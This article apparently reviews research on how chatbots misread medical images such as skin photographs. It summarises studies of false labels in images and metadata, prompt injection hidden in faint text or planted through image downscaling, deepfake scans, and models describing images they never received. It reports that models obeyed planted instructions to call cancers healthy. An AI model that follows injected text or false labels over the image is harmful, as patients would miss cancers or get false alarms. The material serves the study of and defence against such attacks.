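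Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of any model on typical anatomy but one of the weaker scores on rare anatomy. The wrong answers suggest that models tend to give the answer that fits typical anatomy. Shown a hand with more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases, and shown a fused kidney, they answered "two" in 96%. The usual answer is right for most people, so a model that gives it can score well on a test of typical cases.

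Several obvious remedies did little. When the prompt warned of rare anatomy, most models improved by 4 to 14 points, and one got worse. Longer reasoning changed the scores on rare anatomy by at most 4 points. In one model family, the version with 235 billion parameters scored 25.9% on rare anatomy, and the version with 2 billion scored 25.0%. When leading models were allowed to answer "Unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

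When the researchers instead gave the models a false expectation of rare anatomy, the models failed on the typical images. The text of the question could thus override a clear picture in either direction, which can lead to false alarms as well as false reassurance. In a small follow-up about treatment decisions, three models did better on rare anatomy than on typical anatomy, apparently because they chose the cautious option whatever the image showed.

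The study identifies a cause of error that a sharper photograph would not remove. However, its questions concern anatomy rather than disease, and the models date from late 2025 or earlier, so it does not establish how often a current chatbot would miss an unusual melanoma, such as one without dark pigment.

### Answers without a picture

Some models describe pictures that they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, by asking them about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included extra instructions that testers commonly add, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

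In one experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin photograph that did not exist. They made the request 200 times and did the same for four kinds of medical scan or recording. The model often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease more often, and melanoma was among the most frequent diagnoses. If the woman's upload failed without warning, she might read a detailed description of a cancer even though the model had received no photograph. A well-designed app would detect the failed upload before sending her question to the model.

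The same researchers found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the images were missing. The models could get most of their correct answers from the wording of the questions and disease statistics. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. A high score on a medical image benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image.

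Photographs more often lose information gradually. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, started with images that MedGemma had diagnosed correctly and with near certainty, including close-ups of skin lesions. They added noise or blur in steps until the image was entirely black. They then looked at the first step where the share of confident, correct answers was no higher than a model would achieve by always giving the most common answer. At that step, MedGemma still chose a diagnosis over "I don't know" in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of these answers were correct, and the image may still have held some useful information. But a user would have had no warning that the model's answers were no longer reliable overall.

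### The wrong skin, or nobody's

A symptom checker can assess a sharp, well-lit photograph correctly and still give the wrong advice if the photograph is old or shows someone else. In the eczema survey, 71 of 100 patients had pictures of their skin on their phones, and those who did had taken a median of 15 in the past year. A user who uploads an old picture by mistake gets an assessment of how their skin looked then. A parent may also upload a picture of the wrong child, or a user may send a picture from a website because it "looks like" their rash. It is unknown how often this happens in symptom checkers.

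The picture from the website may also not show a real person. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini produced skin cancer pictures of inconsistent quality on request, while Claude and Copilot refused. In Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues' *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dermatology doctors recognised 70.8% of the images made by older generators.

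Newer generated images may be harder to recognise as fake. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists one generated photograph of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, among three real ones. Eight of nine trainees identified the fake, but only eight of 22 experienced dermatologists did. A test with one fake image cannot show that experience makes doctors worse at the task. Chatbots were unreliable too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted the fake as real, while Gemini 3 Pro identified it but also rejected two of the three real photographs.

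The larger studies concern X-rays. In one experiment, only seven of 17 radiologists noticed anything artificial before they learned that the set contained generated images, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that once the radiologists knew, they told real images from generated ones with 75% accuracy, while the accuracy of four AI models ranged from 57% to 85%.

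Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer generators in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. Four radiologists recognised as fake 56.1% of the X-rays generated from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those generated from a text description and a real, healthy X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays fake. Generating an image from a real X-ray resembles adding a rash to a real photograph of an arm. If the same is true of skin photographs, people cannot be relied on to notice the change, which is one reason provenance checks examine a file's origin instead of its appearance.

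### Ordinary error as the baseline

To measure an attack on GPT-4.1, a tester has to run the same photographs with and without the tampering and count the answers that change from right to wrong. Counting every wrong diagnosis as a success would overstate the attack's effect, because the model's first three suggestions miss the diagnosis in about 75% of untouched cases like those in the Yale study. With 1,000 such photographs, an attack that did nothing would appear to succeed about 750 times.

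The baseline also limits how much damage an attack can do. GPT-4.1 recognised 36.4% of severe cases from images alone, so it would miss 636 of 1,000 severe cases without an attack. An attack that hid half of the remaining 364 would raise the total to 818. The model would then miss about 82% of severe cases under attack, but the attack would have caused only 18 of those percentage points.

Harmless changes can turn right answers into wrong ones too. Simple transformations such as rotation caused the older classifiers to make errors on up to 22% of lesions, and adding ordinary doctors' notes made a third of GPT-4.1's correct answers wrong. Testers therefore need a control, such as a neutral caption of the same length as the false label. If the neutral caption makes as many correct answers wrong as the false label does, the false claim itself caused no extra errors.

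Attacks still matter because an attacker can choose the patient and the direction of the error, whereas ordinary errors occur wherever the photograph or the model is weak. A seller of skin cream, for example, only needs the model to recommend the cream. Attacks can also do more harm as models improve. If a future model recognised 950 of 1,000 severe cases, people would have more reason to trust it, and an attacker could hide up to 950 cases instead of 364.

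## Words in the picture taken as evidence

A false label contradicts the skin shown in the same picture. In the screenshot from last year's skin app, for example, the words "low risk" appear under a mole that may since have become a melanoma. In several experiments, models almost always gave the answer in the text, even when it was wrong.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

The OpenAI paper *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described this weakness well before chatbots commonly accepted photographs. It examined CLIP, the encoder described earlier, which learned by matching images to captions. To classify a picture, CLIP turns it and a list of candidate captions into vectors, then picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's. The paper's contributor notes credit Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was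 learning to read.

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes single units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One responds to pictures of spiders, to the word "spider" and to Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP also recognised an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten paper note reading "iPod". OpenAI called these manipulations typographic attacks and said that they require "no more technology than pen and paper".

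Some of the error came from how the researchers posed the question. CLIP had to choose from a list of captions, none of which described an apple with a note stuck to it. Better-worded captions later made the error much less common, which suggests that CLIP's vector still held information about the apple.

At the time, OpenAI considered the weakness specific to CLIP, according to The Decoder. Later tests found it in many other models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark called SCAM, which tested 99 vision-language models on real-world scenes containing misleading text and found an average accuracy drop of 26%.

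### Why a word can outweigh a lesion

Part of the cause lies in the vision encoder, whose attention heads determine how much each patch's vector draws on the others. According to *Not What You Asked For*, specialised heads in CLIP's later layers carry information from patches of lettering into the summary vector that CLIP compares with the captions. Researchers at the University of Virginia identified such heads in five versions of CLIP and shifted the heads' attention away from the image patches (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, 2026). Recognition of mislabelled objects improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 1%. A symptom checker could not simply adopt this fix, because it also has to read pill bottles and lab reports.

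The language part of a model can also bias its answers toward text. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models images together with passages of text that pointed to a wrong answer. They then looked at cases in which the image alone and the text alone led a model to different answers. On everyday photographs, the answer matched the text-only answer 86% of the time for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open-weight model, and 10% of the time for Claude Sonnet. Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text reduced its preference for text only from 16.8% to 14.2%. The researchers suggest that the bias comes from training, since these models are built on language models trained mainly on text.

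Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, propose a different explanation, which is that text often wins because it is stronger evidence. They measured the preferences of four small open-weight models as log-odds. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the text's answer and the probability of the image's answer, so zero means that the two are equally likely and a positive number favours the text. When a model received both sources, its preference *s* was close to a weighted sum:

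*s* = π₀ + β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V

Here π₀ is the model's preference from the question alone. The terms e_T and e_V are the shifts in that preference when the model receives only the text or only the image, and β_T and β_V are the weights it gives to the text and the image.

Suppose a model has no initial preference and gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the image a weight of 1. Evidence is scored in log-odds, with positive scores favouring "benign" and negative scores favouring "malignant". If a label scores +3 and a blurry mole scores −1.5, the weighted sum is 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = +0.3, or a 57% probability of "benign". The model favours the label's answer even though it gives the image more weight, because the label's score is larger. If a sharper photograph scored −2.5, the sum would be −0.7 and the probability of "benign" would fall to 33%.

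This rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including on combinations of blurred images and garbled text that the researchers had not used to set the weights. On undamaged inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. The researchers had expected this because the passage stated an answer outright, while the model had to work out the other answer from the picture. If the rule also holds for skin, a false label will do most harm when the model has trouble interpreting the lesion.

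However, both studies supplied the text separately instead of printing it in the image, and neither used medical pictures. Models also do not always favour text over images. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that several models favoured the image so strongly that they could not accurately report a conflicting caption.

In experiments with medical records, models relied much more on text than on images. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) paired X-rays with the clinical histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis, and accuracy fell to between 17% and 34%, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the X-ray and keeping the history made only 2% to 15.5% of previously correct answers wrong. *MEDSYN* (2026) found that one model gave far more attention to text than to images in complex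 clinical cases. The gap narrowed when random text replaced the clinical text, so the meaning of the words matters as well as their presence.

### One word on 52 skin lesions

The most direct test on skin is *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), which used 52 dermoscopic images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration's archive. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 26 of the lesions as benign moles and 26 as invasive melanomas. In April 2026, the researchers submitted the images to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through the companies' web interfaces, as an ordinary user would.

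Each image came in four versions: unaltered, with a small one-word false label in a corner, with the same label in the file's metadata, and with the label in both places. The label was "malign" for a benign mole and "benign" for a melanoma. In the prompt, the researchers asked for a diagnosis of benign or malignant, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and seven other details, such as the patient's age and the size of the lesion. They repeated every query three times, for a total of 1,872 diagnoses.

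| Accuracy | Unaltered image | Word in corner | Word in metadata | Word in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Distraction cannot explain these results. A word that only confused a model, or covered something useful, would push its accuracy towards 50%, the score for guessing between two options. A model can score zero only if it has information about the diagnosis and gives the opposite answer, and the label supplied that information.

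The labels led to both missed melanomas and false alarms. By majority answer over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified 16 of the 26 melanomas when the images had no label and none when they had one. With labels, it also called 17 benign moles malignant that it had judged benign without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already missed 22 of the melanomas without a label, so there were few more for it to miss. The main effect on Gemini was 26 new false alarms.

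Asking the same question three times would not help a user spot a wrong diagnosis, because the models almost always repeated their answers when the picture contained a label. GPT-5.4 changed its diagnosis between rounds for 25% of the lesions without a label, but it never did so with one. Across all three models, no more than 1.9% of lesions received inconsistent answers in any labelled condition.

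The other sign is a rise in stated confidence, which averaged 0.5 points for Claude, 1.1 for Gemini and 6.3 for GPT-5.4 across the three labelled conditions. Confidence fell in two of the nine combinations of model and condition, by at most 2.8 points.

The rest of each answer also looked normal, so a reader would see much the same description of the lesion next to a reversed diagnosis. Average accuracy on the seven other details fell only from 45.9% to 44.3%. Only the estimates of lesion size became significantly worse, with the share of acceptable estimates falling from 60.5% to 53.2%.

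### Calculating how often the models followed the label

A model that is wrong 40% of the time without help will match many false labels by coincidence. A short calculation separates these matches from answers the label caused.

Let *f* be the share of answers that follow the label regardless of the picture. The label is always false, so all of these answers are wrong. Assume that the remaining share, 1 − *f*, is as accurate as the answers about unaltered images. Then:

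accuracy with label = (1 − *f*) × clean accuracy

*f* = 1 − (accuracy with label ÷ clean accuracy)

For GPT-5.4 with the word in the corner, *f* = 1 − 1.9 / 58.3, or about 97%. For Claude Opus 4.7 with the word in the metadata, *f* = 1 − 0.6 / 62.2, or about 99%. In the other seven conditions, accuracy was zero, so *f* is 100%.

The sample was small, so these figures are imprecise. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 1.9%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 5.5%, which would put *f* at about 91%. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats three answers about the same lesion as independent.

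The calculation also assumes that a model is equally likely to follow the label on every image, but GPT-5.4's three correct answers were all for one melanoma, which it had misclassified by majority vote without the label. Once the label appeared, each model misclassified every lesion it had classified correctly by majority vote without it.

### How far the result applies

Güler and colleagues describe their design as a worst case, because whoever adds the label has to know the true diagnosis. A skin cream seller who labeled every picture "benign" would mislead only people with dangerous lesions.

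The models also had to choose between two answers, one of which closely matched the label. They could not reply that the picture was unclear or that the label seemed to conflict with it. A chatbot answering the woman's open question could say either, but the study does not measure how often it would.

The images were also hard to classify. Many of the benign moles were atypical, and the models did only slightly better than guessing on the whole set. Barua and colleagues propose that a label can decide the answer when the image provides weak evidence, so the same label might have less influence on a clearer case. None of the patients had either of the two darkest skin types on the scale used.

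The metadata result is the least certain. A word in the metadata can change the diagnosis only if the product passes it to the model or to a tool the model uses. Güler and colleagues could not inspect the three companies' software, so they do not know which metadata fields it read or at what stage. Until another group repeats this part of the experiment, it is unclear whether the result applies to these products generally or only to how they handled files in April 2026. Removing the metadata before any component reads the file would prevent it from affecting the diagnosis.

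No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on the three companies' newer models. The closest follow-up, *Coupled or Independent?*, used smaller open-weight models but tested them on ordinary clinical photographs instead of dermoscopic images. It examined a two-part system. One part searched a collection of skin photographs for similar cases and took the majority diagnosis, and the other was a vision-language model that was also given those cases. The researchers added false diagnostic statements to 344 test photographs from Brazil.

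The false statements shifted the search encoder's vectors towards the statements' meaning. Neutral text of the same size, position, contrast and length produced no detectable shift of this kind, and neither did blur or heavy JPEG compression. The experiment by Güler and colleagues lacked this control.

Text size also mattered. The encoders began to respond to the meaning of the text when the letters were between about 6 and 10 pixels tall after resizing. In the example of the woman's photo, the software shrinks the picture twelvefold, so letters 60 pixels tall end up 5 pixels tall and probably have little effect. A model that shrinks the picture only threefold receives the same letters at 20 pixels tall. Higher resolution therefore makes small labels easier to read as well as helping the model see small moles.

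Cropping had a similar effect. When the system cropped the picture to the lesion before searching, the nearby text stayed large enough to read. Both parts then gave the same wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 35% when the system searched with the full picture. With only two possible diagnoses, the parts always agree when both are wrong, so comparing their answers cannot reveal the error.

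### False readings in surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested false labels on clearer images. The researchers chose 100 short clips from operations and colonoscopies in which the right answer was easy to determine. The eight tasks included finding a needle or sponge left in the abdomen, spotting a polyp and detecting bleeding. The label imitated the status display of a detection system and reported a false result, for example that the system had found no polyp. In another condition, the researchers put a false statement in the typed question instead.

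The table also lists a label-following rate, calculated with the same formula. These rates are approximate for tasks with more than two possible answers, because some of the lost answers may have gone to an option other than the one on the label.

| Model | Accuracy, no false text | False statement in question | False label throughout clip | *f* for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% | 38% |
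| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% | 70% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% | 77% |

These models are older than those in the skin study, but they followed the label less often. The clearer images are one plausible reason, although the studies also differed in their tasks, labels and prompts. How long the label appeared also affected accuracy. A label in the first frame alone reduced accuracy to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

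The researchers looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips with visible bleeding and ten without. Without a label, three of the four models recognised the bleeding in every clip that showed it. When a label said there was no bleeding, their accuracy fell to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

The opposite label, which reported bleeding, caused false alarms on clips without any. Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on these clips fell from 70% to 3%, o4-mini-high's from 97% to 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 90% to 67%. In an operating theatre, repeated false alarms could interrupt the surgeon or lead staff to ignore a real one. Less conspicuous labels, such as text styled as an equipment reading, generally reduced accuracy less, but o4-mini-high did just as badly with the fake equipment reading as with the obvious label.

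In another test, the models had to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. A false label made these intermediate answers less accurate too. For o4-mini-high, accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%, as did accuracy on the verdict. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the label disrupts an early stage of visual processing instead of just overriding the final decision.

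The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. The model writes its intermediate answers after receiving both the image and the label, so it may write steps that fit the label's verdict without any change in how its encoder processed the blood in the image. Either way, a reviewer who checked the reasoning might find a consistent but false account. Writing out the steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

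### Pen marks and watermarks

The labels in the pathology study by Clusmann and colleagues imitate marks that people make in routine work. The earlier survey found such marks on many slides in German hospitals. They are also common in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research collection, where an average of 11.6% of the slides screened had pen marks. Models trained on such images may learn that the writing on a slide usually matches the diagnosis.

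The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides from 72 cases. They showed each slide without a label, with a correct label and with a false one, and ran every query three times. They then repeated the experiment, telling the models in the prompt to ignore labels, for a total of 3,888 observations. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025, according to EKFZ for Digital Health, a Dresden research centre that helped lead it.

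In one part of the experiment, simulated handwriting gave the tumour's stage, the number of affected lymph nodes or a genetic mutation. All three models scored 0% when the handwriting was false. When it was correct, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%. Average accuracy without writing ranged from 31% to 64%, depending on the task.

In the other part, the researchers added the logo of an invented ovarian or prostate cancer centre to slides that carried no diagnosis, and asked which organ the tissue came from. Accuracy was between 0% and 9% with the wrong centre's logo and between 90% and 100% with the right one.

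Telling the models to focus on the tissue and ignore labels had no significant overall effect. Under false labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 6.5%, and GPT-4o's stayed at zero. The researchers had also asked the models to flag suspicious or conflicting material, but the models flagged slides with false handwriting significantly more often than unlabelled slides in only one of the three tasks.

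### Prompt injection or bad testimony?

All three medical studies call their manipulations prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to any deceptive text or image that conflicts with the user's actual prompt, whereas security researchers apply it only to instructions. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against misleading image text, separates text that a model treats as evidence about the picture from text that redirects the model as an instruction. By that distinction, the word "benign" in the corner of a picture is evidence, because it is a claim about the picture that may be false, not an instruction.

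The broader term is reasonable because a false label reaches the model by the same route as a hidden command, and the person who adds it can decide the diagnosis. The patient did not ask the model to consult the label and may not know it exists, particularly if it is in the metadata. The models in the skin study also may not have treated the label as evidence. The prompt asked for one of two words, and the file contained one of them or something very close to it. A model that copied the word would have produced the same results.

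The case for treating a false label as bad testimony starts with the fact that most labels are true. Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge that a handwritten note on a slide probably records a pathologist's earlier diagnosis and is more often right than wrong. Following it can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor can tell benign from malignant lesions in these pictures 60% of the time and believes that labels are right 90% of the time. A picture that looks malignant gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, in favour of cancer. A "benign" label gives odds of 9 to 1 against it. If the two sources are independent, the combined odds are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1 that the lesion is benign. The doctor should follow the label, and would do so for every picture in the set. If someone had secretly reversed all the labels, the doctor would get every picture wrong.

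The zeros in the skin study could therefore reflect misplaced but understandable trust. The bleeding clips are harder to excuse, because three of the four models had identified the blood in every clip before the label appeared. A surgeon who could plainly see bleeding would probably question the display. But the comparison with doctors is partly guesswork, since none of the three studies showed doctors the falsely labelled images.

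An experiment suggests that a forged document can make a model either more or less likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open-weight models yes-or-no questions about medical scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed, and in half of the conversations also attached an image of a fabricated prescription. Under one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 45.9% of its correct answers without the prescription and 89.6% with it. Under another, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned fewer with the prescription (50.9%) than without it (77.7%), apparently because the document led the model to re-examine the scan.

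In 915 conversations, a model rejected the prescription as evidence and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it later adopted the wrong answer. Accepting a claim after rejecting the evidence for it is not weighing evidence in any normal sense. Pressure from the user probably contributed, but the study does not separate the effect of the document from that of the accompanying message.

Further experiments could help separate these explanations. Testers could state the same claim in words that do not match any answer option, so that the model could not simply copy it. They could also vary the stated source, for example by attributing the label to a biopsy report in one version and a neighbour in another. A model that takes the source's reliability into account should follow the label more often when it is attributed to the biopsy report.

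On present evidence, "bad testimony" is the better description of most false labels, because they contain claims rather than commands. Developers who treat the problem as prompt injection in the narrow sense will train models to disregard commands in images and build filters that search for commands. Neither measure would catch the word "benign". Removing all text would, but it would also discard correct labels, which a patient may have good reason to include.

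If the problem is that the tool accepts the words as testimony, it has to check where a claim comes from and how it compares with the picture. With the old screenshot, the tool could assess a copy of the picture without the words, tell the woman that its assessment differs from the printed result, and ask when she received that result. This would not make a poor visual assessment reliable, but it would show her the disagreement.

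Güler and colleagues call for a qualified dermatologist to review these assessments. A dermatologist who sees the labelled picture and the model's confident answer may also believe the label and repeat the error. Examining the mole itself, or an unlabelled photograph, would provide evidence unaffected by the label.

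## Instructions hidden in an image

An instruction hidden in an image, unlike a false label, can work without making any claim about what the image shows. For example, the same hidden recommendation for a skin cream can work beside any rash, so the seller who hides it doesn't need to know what the photograph shows. The damage can go beyond a wrong diagnosis, because some chatbots that accept photographs can also read medical records and send messages.

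### Commands and material in one input

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions contained in the material it is supposed to process. A symptom checker combines the developer's standing instructions and the user's question with outside material, such as a photograph. The attack succeeds when the model carries out a command in that material against the intentions of the developer or the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then relying on the response as if a firm boundary separated the two.

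In a direct injection, the user types the overriding command. The health-system review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to bypass a model's safeguards through role-play or unusual phrasing. In an indirect injection, somebody else plants the command in material that the system later processes. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in a CV to make the recruiter's AI approve the application.

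The woman with the darkened mole would face an indirect injection if she uploaded a picture of a similar mole from a website for comparison and did not notice that it contained a command. *Abusing Images and Sounds* (2023) points out that even a model with no connection to the outside world is vulnerable to this attack, because the user uploads the image.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the entered text, so the database never runs that text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. According to David C, a model only predicts the next token from everything before it, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

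Developers cannot simply train a model to stop following instructions, because it has to follow them to be useful. In *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison called language models gullible and added that "we need them to stay gullible".

### Why the markers fail

Developers try to create a boundary with the markers and training described earlier. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates why models often fail to respect these markers.

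The researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal vectors to estimate which source the model has assigned to each token: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its answer or a tool's output. They trained the probe on identical passages of web text placed inside each source's markers, so it could not learn to recognise a source by its style.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The style of the passages influenced the scores far more than the markers did. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with none. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's text, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

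The probe's scores also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, 2% succeeded in the group where the probe measured the least confusion about the source, and 70% succeeded in the group where it measured the most.

These experiments used text only. An instruction in a photograph reaches the model as image patches, which may carry stronger signs of their origin than text does. But models can read printed words in images, so a written instruction in a photograph could plausibly cause the same confusion if it resembles a user's request.

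### Eighteen cancers and four models

The best-known early demonstration of an instruction hidden in an image dates from October 2023, soon after OpenAI added image uploads to GPT-4. Riley Goodside, an engineer known for experiments with prompts, uploaded a white square that looked blank but contained off-white text, and asked GPT-4 what was written on it. The model replied that it did not know and mentioned a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora, as the text had instructed.

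The 2025 oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications*, tested whether similar instructions could hide a cancer. The researchers collected images from 18 patients with malignant lesions that looked suspicious and had been confirmed in a laboratory. They used three images of each of six types: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and pictures of melanomas. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template with a space for abnormalities. The planted instruction told the model to name the organ but report it as healthy.

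The researchers typed the instruction into the question, placed it in the image, or placed it in a different image that they sent just before the target image in the same chat. They also varied the contrast and size of the text in the images. They repeated each combination three times and reported 594 attacks in total.

They tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. They excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards prevented it from assessing radiology images. The table gives the lesion miss rate, the share of replies that failed to report the cancer. The last column adds a calculation based on these rates.

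| Model | Missed without the instruction | Missed with the instruction | Share of otherwise detected lesions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

GPT-4o and Reka Core were about equally susceptible to the hidden instruction, assuming that it never helped a model find a lesion. The study defines its attack success rate as the rise in the miss rate, which was 67 percentage points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. That rise can't exceed the share of lesions a model reported without the instruction, which was 78% for GPT-4o and 59% for Reka Core. As a fraction of those lesions, the attack hid about 86% for both models (67 / 78 and 51 / 59).

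The miss rates also leave out some successful injections. In some replies, a model listed no abnormalities but added that it had ignored them as instructed, which is strong evidence that it obeyed a command. The physician who scored the replies counted these as harmless because a reader would notice the problem.

Instructions in the question and in the target image caused harm in almost every combination, though they caused less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Instructions in the preceding image caused less harm overall. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a model may write out the hidden instruction when it describes the preceding image, which gives its safeguards a better chance of detecting it.

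The average success rate ranged from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope slides. The melanoma results come from only three pictures, too few to reliably estimate the danger to people who photograph their moles. Having only 18 cases also limits the precision of the overall rates, because repeating a query for the same case adds much less information than testing another patient.

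### Two attempted remedies

The researchers tried two ways of stopping the attack, separately and together. One was a sentence in the prompt reminding the model to follow the highest ethical standards as a responsible medical AI system. The other was a supervisor, a second copy of the same model, which received the first copy's answer and had instructions to search the image for malicious content. The supervisor could repeat the answer or replace it with its own.

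None of these measures made a significant difference for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder reduced successful attacks from 35 of 54 scenarios (64.8%) to 15 (27.8%).

The supervisor was vulnerable because it processed the same image and could follow the same hidden instruction. It also received an answer that the attack might already have corrupted. Clusmann and colleagues attribute Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better result to Anthropic's alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want. That is possible, but the experiment did not compare training methods. Even with the reminder, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

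### The models that came afterwards

All four models date from 2024. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 Instant to answer health questions for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users. Anthropic has replaced both Claude models with several later generations, including Claude Opus 4.7, which Güler and colleagues used in their test of false labels.

*Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, 2025) repeated much of the oncology experiment on models from 2025. It also used images of 18 confirmed cancers, three of each of the same six types. Prompt injection succeeded in 38% of attempts on MedGemma, 48% on Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% on GPT-5 and 69% on Claude 4.1 Opus. These rates are no clear improvement on the 33% to 67% range for the 2024 models, although differences in the instructions could affect the comparison.

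Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant, but one medical model is little evidence for that. If they also measured success as a rise in missed lesions, MedGemma may rank well partly because it missed more lesions to begin with. It performed much worse than GPT-4.1 on the Yale photographs described earlier.

No published study appears to have repeated the oncology experiment on the leading models of late 2026, so the current success rate of instructions hidden in photographs of moles is unknown.

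### What the user sees and what the model receives

A user can overlook an instruction that a model reads easily. The simplest way to hide one is to write it in a colour close to the background, as in Goodside's white square. If the two colours differ by only a few steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale, most people will not notice the letters on a phone, but the encoder still receives different numbers for the letters and the background.

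Clusmann and colleagues tested instructions written in dark letters on a black background, which is common around radiology scans. For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text was about as harmful as large, clear text. On the Claude models, faint text was much less effective than clear text, with the miss rate falling from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no instruction, so faint text probably had no effect on that model, and the difference shows how much such small samples can vary.

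Faint text is harder to hide in a photograph of a forearm than in a scan, because skin has texture and shadows instead of a uniform black margin. Screenshots and pictures from websites are easier to use because they often have plain borders. The text must also remain readable after the compression that many apps apply to uploaded pictures.

Another method uses the shrinking step to make text appear only in the smaller copy the model receives. When the woman's photograph is shrunk to a twelfth of its width and height, the simplest software keeps one pixel from each block of 144 and discards the rest. Less than 1% of the original pixels would then determine the whole smaller picture, and the user would be unlikely to notice changes to them. Better software calculates a weighted average, but some pixels still count more than others. An attacker who knows how the software works can alter those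 pixels to form a message.

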